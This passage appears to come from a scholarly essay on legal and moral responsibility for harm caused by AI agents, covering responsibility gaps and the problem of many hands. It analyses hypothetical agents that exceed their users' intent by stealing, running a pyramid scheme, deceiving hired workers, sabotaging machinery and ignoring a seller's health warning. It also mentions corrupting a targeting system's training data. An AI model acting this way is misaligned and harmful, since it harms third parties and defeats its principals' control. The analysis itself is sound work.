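In Krook's own, very similar example, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money", and it sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, hiring people online to register a company and organise meetings. The user returns some weeks later and is shocked. Krook concludes that neither the user nor the developer intended a crime, that the agent cannot be a defendant, and that the people it hired may not have known what they were part of.

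Abbott and Sarch compare a real program with an imaginary one. Random Darknet Shopper, part of an art project, had $100 in bitcoin to spend each week on an online marketplace. It bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, and in 2015 the Swiss police seized it along with its purchases. Anyone who has a program buy things at random on the darknet can expect it to buy drugs, and Abbott and Sarch regard the case as fairly straightforward. They then imagine a program that buys necessities for student rooms, learns to use cheaper websites and ends up buying Ecstasy in a way its developers could not reasonably have foreseen. They call this a "Hard AI Crime", in which a machine in effect commits the crime and no identifiable person acted with criminal culpability.

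The user in version 3 is even less to blame. Running a program that turns out to steal is not theft, just as owning a dog that turns out to bite is not assault. If anyone committed a crime, it was probably because of what they knew about the agent beforehand or what they did after learning of the theft.

### What lesser fault could reach

Many offences do not require intention. Recklessness, as Coco defines it, means foreseeing a substantial and unjustified risk and going ahead anyway. In England it is enough for criminal damage but not for theft. Suppose the agent in version 2 makes money by sabotaging a competitor's machinery. A user who realised it might do this and let it run anyway could be guilty of criminal damage. If the agent stole from the competitor instead, the same recklessness would not make the user guilty of theft.

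Recklessness will be easier to prove when the software issues warnings. Hörnle suggests that courts could be readier to find recklessness when a user ignores a warning from a machine that monitors them, such as a car that detects a tired driver. She wonders how much allowance courts will make for people's dislike of being bossed around by a machine. An agent that asks for approval before a suspicious transfer raises the same issue, because a user who clicks "yes" may have read the warning or may have clicked without looking, as they did for the last fifty requests.

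Courts can also treat wilful blindness, which means suspecting the truth and deliberately avoiding confirmation, as a form of knowledge. A user who tells an agent to "make money and don't tell me how" may well suspect that it could break the law. But that suspicion is not the same as intending the agent to steal, and a prosecutor would have to show that the user was content for it to steal if necessary.

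Wilful blindness is more useful for showing intent after the first theft. If large sums arrive from strangers' accounts and the user carefully avoids asking about them before telling the agent to continue, it is hard to believe that he doesn't intend the next theft. In England, a person also commits a separate offence if he knows that stolen money has reached his account and dishonestly leaves it there. The user in version 2 can therefore become a criminal later, even if he wasn't one when he gave the instruction.

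Negligence requires no awareness of the risk, but few serious crimes can be committed negligently. The main exception is manslaughter. Bar News sets out the Australian test: the defendant must have fallen far short of reasonable care when there was a high risk of death or really serious injury. This could apply to someone who lets an untested agent control a hospital's drug pumps. It could not apply to the bank theft, however careless the user was, because nobody's life was in danger.

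A user might also be guilty for failing to act. Coco gives the example of someone who realises that an AI system is causing unlawful harm, has a duty to stop it and deliberately does nothing. The common law imposes few such duties, but one of them fits AI agents rather well. In *R v Miller* (1983), a man fell asleep while smoking, woke to find his mattress on fire, moved to another room and went back to sleep. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had started the fire by accident and then knowingly left it to burn. A user who has a stop button and discovers that his agent is sabotaging machinery is in a similar position.

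A developer who deliberately builds an agent to steal is a thief by the same reasoning as the user in version 1, and customers who unsuspectingly type "make money" are innocent. An ordinary developer, however, does not intend theft. Just Security notes that where the law requires proof that a defendant acted knowingly or wilfully, the unpredictability of generative AI arguably shields its developers.

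The law often treats practical certainty as intention, but the certainty normally has to concern the harm in the particular case, and the developer in version 2 knew nothing about this user or these account holders. A prosecutor might reply that a developer with millions of users can be practically certain that its agent will eventually commit a crime for one of them. But carmakers can predict that people will die in their cars every year, and nobody regards them as murderers.

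In version 1, the user's decision to steal is a free and informed act, which normally relieves earlier contributors of responsibility. The developer could still be an accomplice, but English law requires an accomplice to know at least the essential facts of the offence. A company that sells a general-purpose agent to the public does not know these facts, unlike a supplier who customises an agent for a client and has been told about the planned robbery.

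Negligence is the more realistic charge against developers when someone dies. Gless, Silverman and Weigend, three criminal law scholars, observe that anyone who lets a self-teaching robot interact with people can foresee that it might get out of control, and that this alone could amount to negligence. They would limit liability to operators who fail to take reasonable measures against the risk, because robots bring large benefits. Hörnle thinks the broader rule, under which a foreseeable risk is enough, might be reasonable when such robots first appear, but doubts it is a good long-term solution. She would rather rely on strict licensing and compensation than punish people merely for developing machines that learn.

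Prosecuting a developer for failing to prevent a user's crime is less promising. Krook mentions a 1907 English case, *Du Cros v Lambourne*, about a man in the passenger seat who could have controlled the driver, but remarks that a developer is not in the passenger seat when someone instructs an AI model. That case also depended on the driver committing an offence, so in version 2 it would not help to prosecute even a user who watched the agent's every step.

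### When the agent hires people

The innocent party so far has been the software, but it can also be a person the agent hires. In one of Krook's examples, a user asks an agent to help rob a bank, and the agent pays different people to rent a van, drive it to an address and teach the user to pick locks. Each job is legal in itself. The user is guilty, but any hired people who know nothing about the robbery are innocent.

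The statutory wording fits cases where the agent hires people. If one of them unwittingly carries stolen property out of a building, the user has procured that conduct by "another person". It makes no difference that the user passed on the orders through software rather than by post.

Now suppose the user only said "make money". The agent pays a woman to open an account, receive payments and forward them, and tells her this is payroll work. The money is stolen, but she is innocent because she believes what she was told. Under the doctrine of innocent agency, responsibility would pass to whoever acted through her. But the agent that deceived her is software, which has no guilty mind in law, and the user wanted nothing illegal. The doctrine moves responsibility from an innocent person to a guilty one, so it doesn't help when everyone in the chain is innocent.

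The hired person's liability depends on what she knows. If she realises that the money is stolen and forwards it anyway, she commits an offence herself, even if her employer is a machine. The same may be true if she suspects that it is stolen and deliberately doesn't ask. Krook notes that an agent can divide the work into such small tasks that nobody sees enough to become suspicious, particularly when several agents each hire their own people.

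It is less clear whether a person is liable for knowingly helping with a crime that the agent carries out itself. Krook thinks such a helper can be guilty as an accessory, because English law allows this even when the person who committed the act cannot be convicted. But in the cases behind that rule, a human had done something wrong, as Cogan had. If a man knowingly rents a server to an agent that then steals from bank accounts on its own initiative, there may be no offence for him to assist. A prosecutor would do better to argue that he used the agent as a tool, but would have to prove that he wanted the theft and did enough to bring it about.

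Some hired people may also get more than their share of the blame. Krook warns that if a user hides behind an anonymous account, so that the hired person is the only human the police can identify, the police would have a strong incentive to hold that person responsible.

Software can also persuade people to commit crimes that they fully understand. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had told a chatbot companion about his plan, and it had replied "That's very wise". Krook argues that a human who encouraged him like this would probably have been guilty as an accessory. The chatbot could not be guilty, but Chail still was, because he knew what he was doing, and a court sentenced him.

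### AI and international crimes

Writers on war crimes have discussed these questions mainly in connection with autonomous weapons. Several of them regard a commander who commits crimes with such a weapon as acting through an innocent agent. The Rome Statute seems to support this view, because it covers crimes committed through another person, whether or not that person is criminally responsible. Coco objects that a weapon is not a person and calls its user a direct perpetrator.

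One of his hypothetical cases shows how the two descriptions can overlap. A cyberwarfare specialist secretly corrupts the data used to train an enemy's targeting system, so that it mistakes hospitals and shelters for military targets. The enemy's forces unknowingly deploy the corrupted system, and it kills civilians, as the specialist intended. Coco treats the specialist as a direct perpetrator, comparable to someone who pulls a trigger, provided that corrupting the data counts as an "attack". Another scholar, Marco Sassòli, would call it indirect perpetration. Sassòli's description has some merit, since the specialist deceived the soldiers who deployed the system and also corrupted the system itself.

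In another case, a general sends an autonomous weapon into a city, knowing that it has mistaken civilians for fighters before, and the weapon destroys a school. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness was enough for the war crime of attacking civilians, so the general could be guilty under its approach. The International Criminal Court normally requires intent and knowledge, which its judges have interpreted as near certainty that the crime will follow, so it might acquit the general on the same facts.

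Some scholars have tried to avoid the problem of intent with a doctrine called extended joint criminal enterprise. The doctrine makes each person who shares a criminal plan responsible for further crimes that were a natural and foreseeable consequence of it. It closely resembles Hallevy's natural-probable-consequence model and, like that model, applies only if there was a criminal plan to begin with. Coco adds that the further act must itself be a crime. He doubts that there is a crime for the plan's members to be responsible for if a machine did everything and no person had the required state of mind. Judges at the International Criminal Court have also avoided the doctrine.

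Coco applies the same reasoning to people who assist. An engineer can aid a crime only if a person commits it, though that person may use a machine to do so. He describes an intelligence officer who oversees a system that flags people by ethnicity and religion. The government later uses the system to round up members of a minority. The officials who carry out the arrests are human, so the officer may be guilty of assisting them. Some courts would require only that the officer knew he was helping, while the Rome Statute requires that he acted for the purpose of helping.

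Negligence is generally not enough for a war crime. If poor testing causes an autonomous weapon to kill civilians, its developers may not have committed an international crime, although a national court might convict them of something like manslaughter.

### Gaps in crimes of intent

Nobody is guilty of the bank theft in version 2, partly because theft requires intent. If the agent instead made money by selling contaminated medicine and a customer died, a user or developer who had been grossly careless about an obvious danger to life could be guilty of manslaughter. This is true even though the agent would be just as autonomous and its choice of means just as unexpected. So version 2 does not show that criminal law is generally unable to hold people responsible for harm caused by AI agents.

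Replacing an employee with an AI agent can still change whether anyone is guilty of a crime. If a clerk steals from customers, an employer who was only careless isn't guilty of theft, and the law accepts this easily because the clerk is guilty. If an AI agent does the clerk's job and takes the customers' money, the employer may be just as careless as before, but there is no longer anyone who could be guilty of theft.

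Legislators could deal with some of these cases by creating new offences. Abbott and Sarch suggest making it a crime to use AI recklessly, or to fail to test and monitor it responsibly. A user who ignored the danger in version 2 could then be convicted for that, without anyone pretending that he meant to steal. But as Abbott and Sarch recognise, such offences are of limited use when nobody was culpable. If the user, the deployer and the developer all took reasonable care and the agent stole anyway, there is no intent, recklessness or negligence to punish.

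## The view that sometimes nobody is responsible

Some philosophers think that when a machine causes harm, there may be nobody morally to blame, just as there may be nobody guilty of a crime. The argument goes back to Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), whose examples include lifts and a toy dog.

### Matthias's argument

Matthias begins with ordinary machines, for which we hold the operator responsible if the machine works as its maker specified, and the maker responsible if it doesn't. If a candle burns normally and sets the house on fire, only the person using it is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is at fault. Matthias thinks the operating manual passes control from the maker to the operator, because the operator can learn from it what the machine will do. For a candle, the manual is just common knowledge.

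No manual can do this for a machine that changes its own behaviour as it learns. The argument then runs as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts.
2. Neither the maker nor the operator fixes the behaviour of a learning machine, because it also depends on what the machine meets in use.
3. So neither of them has enough control over what it does.
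4. The machine cannot bear responsibility either.
5. So nobody is responsible.

In one of Matthias's examples, a lift in an office building learns its users' traffic patterns. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can say that the lift had adjusted its own settings since installation, so nobody could have predicted or prevented the delay. In another, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, and it runs into a small child.

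Matthias regards such errors as unavoidable in a machine that learns by trial and error, rather than as defects. Human supervision does not always help, because people often use these machines where no supervisor is available or quick enough. One of his examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist, which nobody would need if an expert were there to check every diagnosis. He concludes that society must either give up learning machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

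This argument also applies to an AI agent that, unlike the lift, does not keep training itself while in use. Its developer trained the underlying model on examples instead of writing its rules line by line, and the agent's behavior also depends on the user's instruction and what it finds online. The user who typed "make money" had no manual from which to predict a theft.

### Sparrow's killer robots

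Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft controlled by an AI system that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. The system understood the situation and had its own reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, so the bombing was not a mistake. Sparrow considers whether the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine could be blamed for this war crime, and rules out all three.

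The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But if they warned the military that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the military accepted that risk. The weapon also learns from experience, so it can make choices that the programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

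The commanding officer seems a better candidate, since an officer who orders artillery fire is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts this comparison for existing weapons but rejects it for a weapon that really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders influence its actions without determining them.

The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine. Sparrow argues that we can hold something responsible only if we can punish it, and that we can punish it only if it can suffer in a way that would move us to sympathy. A machine that could suffer like this would be a moral person, and sending it to war would defeat the purpose of using robots, because we would have to care about its death as much as a soldier's.

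Sparrow adds a moral rule to Matthias's argument and applies it to autonomous weapons. He says a war is just only if we can hold someone responsible for the deaths in it. Otherwise we treat our enemies "like vermin", and their relatives never learn who decided to kill them or why. He accepts that accidents happen in any war, but he argues that a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible breaks the rule, so armies should not use it.

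No equally strict rule applies to an agent that buys and sells things. We let people drive cars and run factories, even though some of the resulting deaths are nobody's fault.

### Which steps the critics reject

Some critics deny that responsibility requires control over the machine while it acts. In *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, Lauwaert and Oimann imagine an army officer who gives a gun to a child, who then kills civilians. Most people would hold the officer responsible even though he could not control what the child did.

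Sparrow uses child soldiers to support the opposite conclusion. Children make real decisions that their commanders don't control, but they understand too little to be responsible for killing. He expects robots to be in the same position for the foreseeable future. Lauwaert and Oimann's verdict is more convincing, since arming a child is already wrong, partly because of the danger to civilians. But that reason also makes their verdict less useful against Sparrow when a commander had good grounds to trust a weapon.

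Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that someone in a prestigious office should agree in advance to take responsibility for whatever the machine does. Da Silva reports that Kiener objects to solutions of this kind because agreeing to take the blame does not make an office-holder deserve it if they did nothing blameworthy. If they did do something blameworthy, they were already responsible, so there was no responsibility gap to fill.

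Other critics accept that responsibility requires control but think people have more of it than Matthias allows. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible for an autonomous weapon. According to Da Silva, the philosopher Peter Königs regards gaps as a "philosophical mirage" because he thinks the harm comes from the recklessness or malice of developers and users. That is true of many cases, but in others the developer and user may have been neither reckless nor malicious.

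Matthias largely assumes that the machine cannot be responsible, and Sparrow argues for this. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes the claim that there would be nobody suitable to punish. Da Silva describes a proposal by Christian List to treat AI systems that meet the conditions for responsibility much as we treat companies. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* objects that Sparrow's argument rests on an incoherent assumption. There is a tension in saying that a machine's decisions are its own enough to excuse everyone else but not enough to make it responsible. However, the example of child soldiers suggests that this combination is at least possible.

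In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) deny that there is a responsibility gap. They argue that some harms are blameless. For the rest, they think indirect blame can go to people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators.

### Wanting someone to punish

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), the legal scholar Danaher argues that people who suffer harm look for a guilty person who deserves to be punished, and that many philosophers of law think they are right to. As robots do more of our work, they will cause more harm, and people will want to punish the robots or the companies behind them. But a robot lacks the mental capacities that guilt requires, and its makers may have neither intended the harm nor been reckless about it. The result is a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone but nobody deserves it.

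Danaher distinguishes this from the problem of compensation, which he thinks strict liability or insurance could solve. In the bank example, the account holders could get all their money back and still want someone punished.

He cites research by the psychologists Carlsmith and Darley, who found that people tend to set punishments according to how wrong the act was and how blameworthy the offender was, even when they say they favour deterrence. Punishing an organisation often doesn't satisfy them. After the 2008 financial crisis, many people wanted individual bankers to suffer, not just their banks.

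Danaher objects to closing the gap by calling it reckless to build any machine with this much autonomy, because we don't treat the makers of other useful products this way. It would also be unfair to punish designers for behaviour they couldn't reasonably have expected.

Danaher concedes that a strict believer in retribution could deny that there is a gap. On that view, we should punish only people who deserve it, and here nobody who deserves punishment escapes it. His argument therefore shows that people may want a wrongdoer badly enough to cause trouble, not that a wrongdoer is missing. They might make scapegoats of programmers, or lose faith in the courts and take revenge themselves. A company might also design its robots to look human so that the public blames the robots.

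### Gaps that might be welcome

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that we should sometimes leave a responsibility gap open for tragic choices, in which every option fails somebody. A doctor with two dying patients and time to save only one may choose sensibly and still feel that she let the other down.

People can pretend that such a choice was easy, pass it to somebody else, or make it themselves and live with the guilt. Danaher sees advantages in passing it on, but the distress often moves to another person. Facebook's content moderators, for example, look at traumatic material so that other people don't have to. A machine feels no distress, so giving it the choice could spare everyone that distress. Giving it the choice works only if we don't look for a person to blame for what the machine decided.

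The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci argues that people cannot get rid of responsibility this way. As Danaher retells the argument, hospital managers who let a machine distribute resources are just as responsible for the result as if they had done it themselves. Danaher replies that delegating a decision can be blameless even if making it would leave anyone feeling guilty. He adds that we should not blame people for the outcome of a tragic choice in the first place.

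That second reply makes the machine less important than it first appears. If managers deserve no blame for an impossible choice, that is true whether they or the machine makes it. Using the machine may spare them guilty feelings and other people's accusations, but it does not change what they deserve. The managers also know in advance that some patients will lose out, whereas Matthias was worried about outcomes that nobody could predict.

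Danaher limits his argument to tragic choices and to systems we have good reason to trust. He also wants open discussion before anyone hands over a decision, because a company could call any awkward choice tragic and use its software to avoid blame. The argument does not apply to the bank theft, because the user who typed "make money" faced no conflict between duties and the account holders would have no reason to be glad if nobody were to blame.

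### What would be bad about a gap?

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, challenges pessimists about responsibility gaps and asks why such gaps would be a problem, which is less obvious than it seems.

Blame may not be necessary to prevent further harm. Lauwaert and Oimann point out that a programmer who can repair the system may prevent the same error without anyone being punished. And if everyone took proper care, there is no carelessness for blame to discourage.

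Another answer is that punishing someone affirms the victim's worth. Lauwaert and Oimann reply that there are other ways to do this, such as a funeral. A ceremony would be little comfort to people whose bank accounts had been emptied. They would rather have an explanation and their money back, and a company can owe them both of these things without having been at fault.

Sparrow's answer is that we owe it to the people we kill to have someone accept responsibility. This is harder to dismiss, but it depends on what is special about killing in war. Danaher's concerns about scapegoats and revenge are also serious, but they are about how people react to a responsibility gap, and the remedy for scapegoating is to stop punishing innocent people.

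*"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, Champagne's reply to Königs, argues that a responsibility gap that bothers nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. This may be right about what the words mean, since Da Silva's definition also starts from people's intuitions. But even firm intuitions can be mistaken, so a definition based on them does not tell us whether anything bad has happened.

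Wrongly concluding that nobody is responsible would clearly be bad. A company that could have prevented a harm has a strong incentive to say that nobody could have known, and people are more likely to believe this if they are used to hearing that sometimes nobody is responsible.

### The careful user

The bank theft is not the best example of a responsibility gap today. Theft is an obvious risk when an agent has access to money, so a developer who never tested for it was careless.

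*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that earns enough to pay for its servers, keeps running after its owner dies and harms someone years later. There may be no living person to blame. But an owner who sets up an agent to run indefinitely, without arranging for anyone to be able to stop it, has arguably already done something wrong.

In the hardest case, the user and the developer are both careful, the instruction states only a goal, and neither had reason to expect the kind of harm that results. Suppose a woman tells an agent to buy a particular second-hand piano as cheaply as it can. She sets a spending limit, tells the agent to be honest and reads its daily summaries, which list its offers but not the times it sent them. The developer tested the agent for fraud, threats and lying, and it passed. The agent finds that the seller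 accepts lower prices when it writes in the middle of the night, so it does this every night for a week. Its messages are polite and truthful. In one reply the seller mentions that losing sleep gives him seizures. The agent carries on, and he has a seizure and is badly hurt.

A human buyer who kept writing at night after reading that reply would be to blame. The agent received the same information and planned its actions well enough that it arguably counts as a minimal agent. If the user and the developer did nothing wrong and the agent cannot be responsible, the case meets Himmelreich's test for a responsibility gap. Lauwaert and Oimann, who reject Matthias's argument about control, also accept that there may be a gap when the consequences are unforeseeable.

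### Predicting an act and controlling a risk

Even if nobody can predict what a machine will do on a particular occasion, Matthias is wrong to infer that nobody has enough control to be responsible. A lift manufacturer cannot predict that a particular executive will miss a meeting, but it can measure how often people wait more than ten minutes and program the lift to give those calls priority. An artillery officer does not know exactly where each shell will land but can decide how close to a village to fire.

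In a footnote, Matthias argues that statistical prediction doesn't help us decide who is responsible, because even if we knew that 97 per cent of lifts work almost perfectly, that would be no guarantee against errors. He is right that it is no guarantee, but we hold people responsible without one, such as the driver with epilepsy, who knew enough about the risk to stay at home.

Elsewhere Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without properly warning of their dangers. He calls this "a different point", but it is the main point for anyone who thinks responsibility can rest on control over a risk. Someone who exposes others to an unreasonable risk can be to blame for the resulting harm, even if nobody could have predicted when or how it would happen.

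Sparrow partly agrees. He says that if a weapon's autonomy meant only that it was unpredictable, the comparison with artillery might hold and the commander would be responsible. His claim that nobody is responsible therefore depends on the machine being able to choose in some sense beyond being unpredictable, which he admits "must remain somewhat mysterious". Unless present AI agents choose in that sense, his argument gives no reason to excuse the people who use them.

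The piano case is still a problem, because it is hard to measure a risk that nobody has thought of. General precautions can prevent some of these unforeseen harms. For example, the user could insist on approving every message, and the developer could limit how often an agent may contact a stranger. But such limits also make the agent less useful, and even a careful person would not adopt all of them. If the user or developer left out a precaution that a reasonable person would have taken, they were careless and can be blamed. But the seller could still be hurt after both had taken every reasonable precaution and so controlled the risk as well as we could ask.

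Knowing that its agent could cause some unexpected harm is also not enough to make the developer blameworthy, since anyone who hires an employee knows the same about the employee.

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp think we should ask whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable. If it was acceptable here, they could call the seizure a blameless harm. Matthias himself accepts that some losses are nobody's fault. He blames nobody, and lets society bear the cost, if a technician on Earth loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm partly because radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive. In the piano case, however, the agent received a warning and carried on. This explains why the seller feels wronged, and it is the best reason for calling the case a responsibility gap rather than an accident. But the warning never reached the user or the developer, so it does not make them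 more blameworthy.

A harm like this one soon becomes foreseeable. Once developers have heard about the seller's seizure, they have a reason to restrict messages at night, and a developer who ignores that reason is careless. So even if nobody is responsible for the first such injury, somebody should be responsible for later ones, though agents may continue to harm people in new ways.

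## The view that responsibility is spread over many people

Large organisations cause harm for which nobody seems fully responsible, even when people make every decision. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute, in so many ways, to what a modern state does that it is hard to say which of them is morally responsible for the result. An AI agent also has many people behind it, and some philosophers think that the supposedly new responsibility gap, which Matthias and Sparrow trace to the machine, is mostly this old problem.

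### Thompson's criteria for blaming an individual

Thompson (2017) argues in *Designing Responsibility* that the two usual answers, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the whole organisation, both distort the idea of responsibility. If we blame a minister who could not have prevented the failure, either we punish the minister unfairly or the minister "takes responsibility" and suffers nothing. If we blame only the organisation, we treat its members as all equally guilty or all excused, whatever each of them did. Thompson does not object to fining an organisation, as long as we also look at the people in it.

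Thompson judges each individual by a causal and a volitional criterion. A person meets the causal criterion if the harm would not have happened without their act or omission. This is easy to meet. When a user types "make money" and the agent steals from bank accounts, the user, the deployer and the developer all meet it. To pick out the most important causes, we have to ask what each person's role required. An oil executive may have contributed less to a spill than the workers on the rig, but still be one of its main causes because he neglected his duty.

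People are still responsible for their part in a harm even if someone else would have done the same in their place. People in organisations often use this excuse, and it is often true that someone else would have done it, because organisations can replace their staff. But if the excuse worked for one person, it would work for every possible replacement, and nobody would be responsible. Thompson therefore sets aside anything else that would have been enough to produce the harm, and counts an act as a cause if the harm would not then have happened without it. The excuse fails for the same reason when a developer says that a competitor would have released the same agent.

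The volitional criterion covers both control and knowledge, and people can meet it to different degrees. An executive can meet it without having foreseen what a particular subordinate would do, as long as he should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, for example because workers were under pressure to finish quickly. Thompson distrusts officials who say they had no choice, since they usually mean that they disliked their options. Regulators may have had to allow risky deep-water drilling, but they could have made the oil companies spend more on safety. Similarly, a deployer whose customers demand an agent that can make payments can still limit how much it may spend.

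In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing, listing it as one of four barriers to accountability. The others are the belief that bugs are inevitable, the habit of blaming the computer, and the practice of owning software without accepting liability for it. All four could appear in the bank theft. Several companies built parts of the system, the developer calls the theft an unavoidable quirk of trained models, the user says the agent did it, and the terms of service disclaim liability for any loss.

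### Hidden culprits, small faults and no fault

People use "many hands" for at least three situations. In the simplest, somebody is at fault but nobody can tell who. Van Hees, in *Moral Responsibility and Mechanism Design*, assumes that particular individuals are responsible but that evidence against them is missing or too expensive to collect. The task is then to design a procedure that reveals the truth. Chains of AI agents could make this harder. *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare*, a review of 21 publications, warns of "compound opacity", where a result comes from exchanges between agents and even their developers may be unable to follow those exchanges. If one agent reads a scan, another drafts the diagnosis and another orders the drug, the error behind a wrong dose could come from any of them.

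Investigators sometimes choose not to name the people responsible. The US commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 interviewed hundreds of people and published a 567-page report, but blamed no individual for failing to prevent the attacks. One of its co-chairs later said that a list of "bad actors" would have blown the commission apart. Thompson understands the political calculation but thinks it made the report less useful as a guide for future officials. A company that investigates its own AI agent faces the same temptation, because it can avoid embarrassing any individual by blaming "systemic factors".

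In other cases we know who contributed, but each person was only slightly at fault. In *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, Storrs-Fox discusses the infected blood scandal, in which Britain's National Health Service gave contaminated blood products to thousands of patients despite a known risk. Doctors, managers and politicians all made mistakes, but many may bear only a little responsibility because they played a small part, worked under pressure or did not fully understand the situation. Thompson likewise concludes that even after we have blamed everyone as far as we fairly can, "the enormity of the outcome exceeds even the collective sum" of what they did.

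The bank theft could be like this if the developer skipped one test, the deployer set the spending limit too high and the user ignored a warning. Each lapse would be minor and common, but together they would empty the accounts. Some writers have proposed formulas for dividing responsibility among the people involved, but these cannot create blame that nobody deserves. The responsibility left unassigned is a partial gap in Da Silva's sense.

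Responsibility is hardest to assign when nobody did anything wrong. *The Problem of Many Hands*, a TU Delft course page, gives a hypothetical example involving a laboratory researcher who studies a new fire-resistant material, a designer who uses it for firefighters' clothing, a fire brigade director who hired the designer, and a worker who cleans the clothes. The material turns out to cause cancer under certain conditions. If all four did their jobs with ordinary care, it is difficult to say who is to blame.

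The combined risk can be unacceptable even when every party takes ordinary care. Suppose five parties contribute to a task: the developer, the deployer, the maker of a payment tool, the operator of a sub-agent and the user. Each takes the care normally expected of it but still has a 2% chance of a failure that would cause harm by itself. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one occurs and causes harm is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%.

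If 2% is the most risk we should accept for the whole task, each of the five parties would have to reduce its own risk to about 0.4%. A rule that allows each party 2% is too lax for a chain of five, even though none of them has broken it. With twenty parties, the same rule would allow a total risk of about 33%.

The same five parties, with the same failure rates, can form a dangerous system or an extremely safe one, depending on whether their failures coincide and whether they act as backups for one another. If any one failure were enough to cause harm, the total risk would be only 2% if the five failures always happened together and 10% if they never did. If harm occurred only when all five parties failed in the same task, and they failed independently, the risk would be about three in a billion.

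Thompson's remedy is promising because somebody often chose the arrangement. Under what Thompson calls prospective design responsibility, an organisation gives particular people the job of monitoring its structure and changing it or recommending changes, so that if they neglect the job and a disaster follows, we know whom to blame. These overseers need both independence and inside knowledge, which are hard to combine because the people who know most about an organisation tend to have friends in it. Thompson also admits that it is ironic to address the problem of many hands by involving more people.

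The obvious overseer of an AI agent is the deployer, which decides what tools the agent can use. A deployer that knew all five failure rates and never worked out the total was careless. But when a user combines services from separate companies, or an agent picks its own sub-agents while it works, nobody may have seen the whole arrangement beforehand.

*Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* similarly argues that responsibility gaps come from how people structure delegation, not from complexity. Its historical cases include stories that can illustrate this claim but not test it, such as those of Talos, the bronze giant of Greek myth, and the golem of Jewish legend.

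### When a group is to blame and its members are not

*Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, a 2015 book by Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers, Sjoerd Zwart and others, uses a narrower definition. As quoted in a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review, the problem occurs when we can reasonably hold a collective morally responsible for an outcome but cannot reasonably hold any individual responsible for it. This requires a collective that can be responsible in its own right. Storrs-Fox describes a widespread view, associated with Christian List and Philip Pettit's book *Group Agency*, that companies and states are such collectives. On this view, they can act on their own goals, and we can sometimes fairly blame them for what they do.

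A group could be to blame even when no member is, because voting can produce a decision that no member supports. Suppose a company's three managers vote on three questions about a new AI agent, and the company releases the agent if a majority answers yes to each.

| | Are the safety tests adequate? | Will the spending limit prevent serious theft? | Can staff stop the agent in time? | Should the company release it? |
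|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Cara | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each of the three managers sees a different serious flaw in the agent and thinks the company should not release it. But they vote on each flaw separately, and only one manager is worried about each, so the agent passes all three votes by two to one and the company releases it. If the agent then steals, every manager can truthfully say that they thought the release was a mistake.

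Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, report that Pettit claimed in 2007 to have found a "problem of no hands", in which a collective is responsible for an outcome but none of its members is. They consider such conclusions too quick. The managers' vote supports their view. Because every question passed by two votes to one, any manager could have prevented the release by changing one yes to a no. Ana would have had to vote against her honest opinion, which partly excuses her. But all three managers could also have objected when they saw the result. They would have a much better excuse if a computer had counted the votes and released the agent before anyone saw the result, though we could then ask who set it up that way.

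In later work, Braham and van Hees distinguish responsibility voids from fragmented responsibility. A void exists when people's combined actions lead to an outcome for which none of them is responsible. Responsibility is fragmented when at least some of the responsible people are responsible for different features of the outcome. In the bank theft, the developer might be responsible for the agent's readiness to steal, the deployer for its access to the accounts, and the user for the vague goal. There would be no void, but nobody would be responsible for the theft as a whole.

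Braham and van Hees (2017), in *Voids or Fragmentation*, prove that for a large class of situations, a decision procedure that gives no single person complete power can rule out voids only if it allows fragmentation. A company could avoid both by letting one person decide everything, but few people know enough about the model, the tools and the customers to do that well.

The whole chain behind an AI agent is probably not a group that can be responsible. *What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?* argues that a random collection of people has no responsibility beyond that of its members, because its members do not cooperate or have any other relationship that would create a further entity to blame. Contracts connect a developer, a deployer and a user, so they are not quite a random collection, but they have no common plan and may never have communicated. Pettit's problem is therefore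 much less likely to arise across the chain than inside the developer's company, where it might arise with the three managers. If five separate firms produce the 9.6% risk without fault, there may be neither an individual nor a group to blame.

Some groups will soon include AI agents as well as people. Storrs-Fox argues that such a group can understand moral matters through its human members, but that it is culpable for a particular act only if it could apply that understanding to the act. The humans must therefore play an appropriate role in bringing the act about. Suppose an insurer uses AI agents to receive, assess and reject claims, and no employee reads the claims. On this view, the insurer may not be culpable for wrongly rejecting one.

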